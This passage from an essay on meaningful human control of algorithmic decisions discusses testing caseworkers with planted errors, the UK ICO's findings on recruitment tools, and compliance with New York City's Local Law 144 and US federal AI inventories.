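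Researchers can instead assign each officer or office to work with or without recommendations for all their cases. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes these designs and considers whether studies measure how the algorithm's effect changes with repeated use. An officer may examine every recommendation in her first week and hardly any after six months, so a flip test on a single afternoon could miss the problem.

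A flip test changes the recommendation but keeps the facts the same. The inspector who tested tracking instead changed a fact in each file to see whether the outcome changed with it. In an office under meaningful human control, decisions should depend strongly on the facts and only weakly on the recommendation.

### Tests among real applications

If an officer confirms a wrong recommendation planted in a live case, the applicant might lose her home because of a test. Airports avoid this problem because the fake weapon exists only on the screen, and an officer who spots it has to inspect the bag again without it. A benefits office could use closed files and have its software block any resulting letter or payment. If it has to use a live application, it should then send the file with its real recommendation to a different officer, since the first may remember the false one. The test would still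 delay the applicant's payment.

Closed files have their own weakness, because the most conscientious officers are the most likely to discover the test. An officer who rings the applicant to ask for a payslip would learn that the case ended a year ago. The office would need someone to answer such requests to keep the test hidden.

Officers can also learn what planted errors look like. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which officers at one airport considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over four years, perhaps because officers improved or because they had seen the same images before. As more officers approached full marks, the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 per person. They propose replacing the easy images regularly. A benefits office could likewise replace its easy planted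 errors with errors from recent appeals.

Officers can know that testing takes place, as long as they don't know which files are tests. Announcing the testing may even make them more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned about the AI's errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those given no information. If the tests run all year rather than for one announced week, that alertness becomes part of ordinary work.

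### Cases with no right answer

Planting an error requires knowing the right answer, and some questions have no answer that everyone would accept, such as whether an applicant had a good reason to leave her last job. For these questions, the office could ask five experienced officers to decide each test file separately, without seeing a recommendation. If all five would pay, a recommendation to refuse is a fair planted error. If they split three to two, neither decision counts as a mistake, and the file is suitable only for a flip test.

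This multiplies the work by five. The panel should also have better information than the officers it tests, such as current payroll data, or it will make the same mistakes.

### Targets that make decisions worse

A manager who considers an override rate of 0.5% suspiciously low might demand at least 5%. The improved model makes five errors in 1,000 files, so even an officer who caught all five would have to change 45 correct recommendations to reach the required 50 overrides. Those 45 applicants would receive wrong decisions, compared with five if nobody reviewed the files.

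A target for catching planted errors is safer, but officers can still game it. If they earn a bonus for each error they catch, they may override any recommendation that looks like a test, so the office must also count the correct recommendations they override. Some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores on planted errors, but they can test each person hundreds of times. A benefits office with ten officers would have too few results on each officer to decide whom to dismiss, but it could use the combined results to decide whether everyone needs more time or access to payslips.

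## Do organisations classify their own systems correctly?

Most rules on automated decision-making leave organisations to judge whether their own systems make decisions or only advise. An employer that believes its software only advises has little reason to test its reviewers by planting errors or timing them, because it doesn't think it makes automated decisions. If it is wrong, applicants lose their safeguards and may never find out.

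### "Decision support" in British recruitment

Between March 2025 and January 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, talked to more than 30 employers about software that scores applications, runs psychometric tests or rates interview answers. According to its *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, many of them were probably making solely automated decisions, although most had told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions by hiring managers.

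The employers had a reason for thinking so, since managers typically saw the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates for the next stage by hand. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, describes a manager who is trained to review every score. The tool marks candidates green, amber or red. He concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated decisions, even though he may have properly considered the green candidates. Binns and Veale warned about this kind of selective automation.

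Since these employers did not think they were making automated decisions, they had not put the legal safeguards in place. Candidates could usually tell that they were taking an automated test, but the ICO's *Key findings* notes that many privacy notices contained only general information or referred candidates to a supplier's policy. Many employers did have an ordinary procedure for contesting a hiring decision and having a person review it, but a candidate who does not know that software rejected her has less reason to use it.

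The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not carry out an audit or investigation. It did not say how many had misclassified their tools, and it did not study outcomes, so we don't know whether any good candidate lost a job as a result. Much of its evidence was that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. Some managers may have read more of the applications than their employers could prove. But employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more confident about their compliance than those that don't, so the problem could be worse among employers that did not take part.

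The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be making automated decisions about job candidates. *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (ICO, 2026) reports that they had committed to act on the ICO's recommendations. The announcement does not name them, so a rejected candidate cannot use it to check whether her case was affected.

Employers often began screening with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and software rejected anyone who gave the wrong answer. The ICO does not count these rejections as automated decisions, because it excludes simple rules. This is sensible for the right to work, since a manager could not lawfully hire the person anyway. But the exclusion also covers qualifications and skills that the employer considers a requirement. Someone who has run a volunteer group may not know whether to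 answer yes to "Have you managed a team?", and a "no" ends her application. An employer could replace its scoring tool with five such questions and truthfully report that it makes no automated decisions.

Misclassification also makes national statistics hard to trust. In a 2024 government survey, 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making automated decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support". It infers that automated decisions really are uncommon, because many systems keep some human involvement. But this inference relies on the kind of label that the ICO found unreliable in recruitment. In a separate survey cited by the ICO, 37% of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The surveys covered different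 groups, so they don't contradict each other, but the 1% is probably too low.

### Silence in New York

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers decide for themselves whether a hiring tool carries enough weight to require a published bias audit and a notice to candidates. In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 employers had published an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

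The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether silence is a violation, and listed seven possible explanations. An employer might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, might have concluded that the law does not cover its tool, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit it prefers to hide, send notices only by email or post, or have put the documents where the students did not find them. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not have seen notices sent only to applicants.

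The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Nobody verified these answers, and employers that reply may differ from those that don't. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

The published audits may give too favourable a picture. They report an impact ratio, which compares the success rates of different groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women go through to the next stage, the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators treat anything lower as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But according to Wright and colleagues, auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would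 score below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the results.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, which took hundreds of hours and found more audits, a total of 116 published by November 2024. It found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that over 98% used applicant tracking software. The difference does not show how many audits were missing or how many companies evaded the law, because some tracking software only stores applications and the law would not cover it.

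The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, could question the law's enforcers directly. In December 2025 his office published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that covered the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

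The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence and public posting. But all 32 companies had published audits, so the review could not identify an employer that had wrongly decided the law did not cover it. The Comptroller's staff also looked for such employers in federal discrimination cases and complaints about hiring software.

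The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations other than through complaints, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But most test calls were misrouted and the department was not actively looking for violations, so such evidence would probably not have reached it. The department may since have become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a research division, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

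### How American agencies label their systems

Federal agencies in the United States publish yearly inventories of their AI systems and mark those with serious effects on people. In December 2024 they listed more than 1,700 uses and marked 227, about one in eight, as affecting rights or safety, a category since replaced by "high-impact". The proportion alone doesn't show whether the labels were right, because agencies also use AI for lower-stakes tasks such as translating documents and searching archives.

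GAO checked earlier inventories and reported in December 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies had given some incomplete or inaccurate data. In 2024 it found that one of the two cybersecurity systems in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory was not AI. Such errors are more likely to come from confusion than avoidance, since the department gained nothing by listing a system it could have left out. But GAO mainly checked whether entries were complete and correct, not whether officials relied on a score more than the agency admitted.

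Since 2025, the Office of Management and Budget has presumed that certain uses are high-impact, including decisions on benefit claims. An agency can still conclude that a listed use is not high-impact, for instance because the output is not a principal basis for the decision. The 2025 inventory form labels these cases separately, so readers can find where an agency disagreed with the presumption, which they cannot do under New York's law.

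### Confusion, vague wording and avoidance

Many of the British employers were probably confused rather than hiding anything, since they openly described to a regulator a process that it then found to be automated. Suppliers may have added to the confusion. The ICO had found in an earlier study that many suppliers did not design or market their scoring tools for making decisions, but employers were using them that way.

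New York's wording creates a different problem, because a manager who reads a CV, looks at a score and forms an impression may not know which weighed most. Two employers can use the same tool and, in good faith, reach opposite conclusions about whether the law covers it. Some of the notices the students found told job seekers that the company did not rely "solely" on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt it from the law. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Employers can therefore err in either direction, and a few probably do more than the law requires.

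Employers can lawfully avoid the law's requirements. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, explains that the law does not apply if human managers play the predominant role. An employer that gives its managers more time and tells them to give the interview more weight than the score has avoided the law by doing something useful. So has the company that told Wright and colleagues it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. But if an employer only rewrites its policy and managers keep sorting candidates by score, the law should still apply, though nobody outside the company will know.

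Employers that pay for an audit and then withhold it do so by choice, not because they misunderstand the law. The penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost much more. A lawyer might therefore advise a company not to publish bad results, and the tools with the worst results would be the least likely to have public audits.

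### Ten thousand applications for 100 jobs

Employers can fairly object that the ICO is asking for the human involvement they bought the software to avoid. In one of the regulator's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 500 hours, more than twelve weeks' work for one person. Reading only the 500 with the highest scores would take managers 25 hours. The ICO acknowledges that these tools necessarily reduce human involvement because their purpose is to save labour. It still requires real involvement in every decision about every candidate, unless the employer accepts that its decisions are automated.

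Employers also told the ICO that automation shortened hiring times and improved retention, although the regulator did not test these claims. Recruiters skimmed large piles of CVs long before they had software, and no law gave the people at the bottom a right to human review. But unlike a tired recruiter, whose mistakes vary from day to day, a scoring tool can reject the same kind of person every time, perhaps at every company that uses it.

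In Britain, a company may save staff time by acknowledging that its software makes decisions. Suppose it tells candidates that software makes the first selection, and 200 of the 9,900 people it rejects ask for a human review. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours, a tenth of the time needed to read every application. DLA Piper expects many employers to take this route because meaningful review is so hard to achieve at large volumes. The same choice is harder in the EU, which generally bans such decisions. Stricter consequences give organisations more reason to avoid saying that a system makes decisions.

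### Making the label harder to get wrong

Written self-assessments work best when an organisation has misclassified its system by mistake. An employer that has to write down who reads the lowest-scoring applications, and for how long, may realise that nobody reads them. The EU's AI Act already requires a written assessment from developers who claim an exemption, but the quality of such documents varies. The ICO found that not every employer had completed a full data protection impact assessment before starting, and that many of the assessments it reviewed did not meet the legal minimum. A company determined to avoid the rules can also write a convincing but false assessment, though it risks being caught.

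Public registers let outsiders compare organisations. New York's law makes this very difficult because the city keeps no central collection of bias audits, and Gerchick and colleagues found employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. Britain's register of government algorithms listed more than 100 systems by November 2025. It covers tools with a significant influence on decisions, so a department cannot leave one out just because an official signs off on the decision.

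A register is complete only if organisations report all their systems. New York City also has an inventory of its own agencies' algorithms. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's follow-up review in 2026 found the inventory still incomplete and reliant on agencies to report their own tools. Registers would be more useful if they included claimed exemptions. Under such a rule, a New York employer with a scoring tool would have to publish either an audit or its reason for not needing one. The city could then check the entries against the vendors' customer lists, and a missing entry would be a violation.

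Presumptions deal with vague wording by shifting the burden of proof. The German courts presume that a recent credit score caused a refusal unless the agency shows otherwise. For New York, Wright and colleagues go further and propose that the law cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This rule would be easy to apply and would give candidates the same protection at two companies that use the same tool. It would also burden employers whose managers really do ignore the score. That is acceptable for duties as light as New York's, but under the EU's ban the employer should be allowed to prove that a person decided.

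None of these remedies shows what managers do with the applications, so regulators also need to inspect some employers. They could start with the software's logs. If the tool marked 7,000 of the 10,000 applicants red, and managers rejected all 7,000 after opening only 70 of their files, then 6,930 people were rejected without anyone reading their answers. An inspector could establish this in an afternoon without asking what the managers were thinking. For the 70 opened files, she would need the slower tests, such as planted errors. Regulators can't visit every employer, but even occasional inspections would give the others a reason to check their own logs first.
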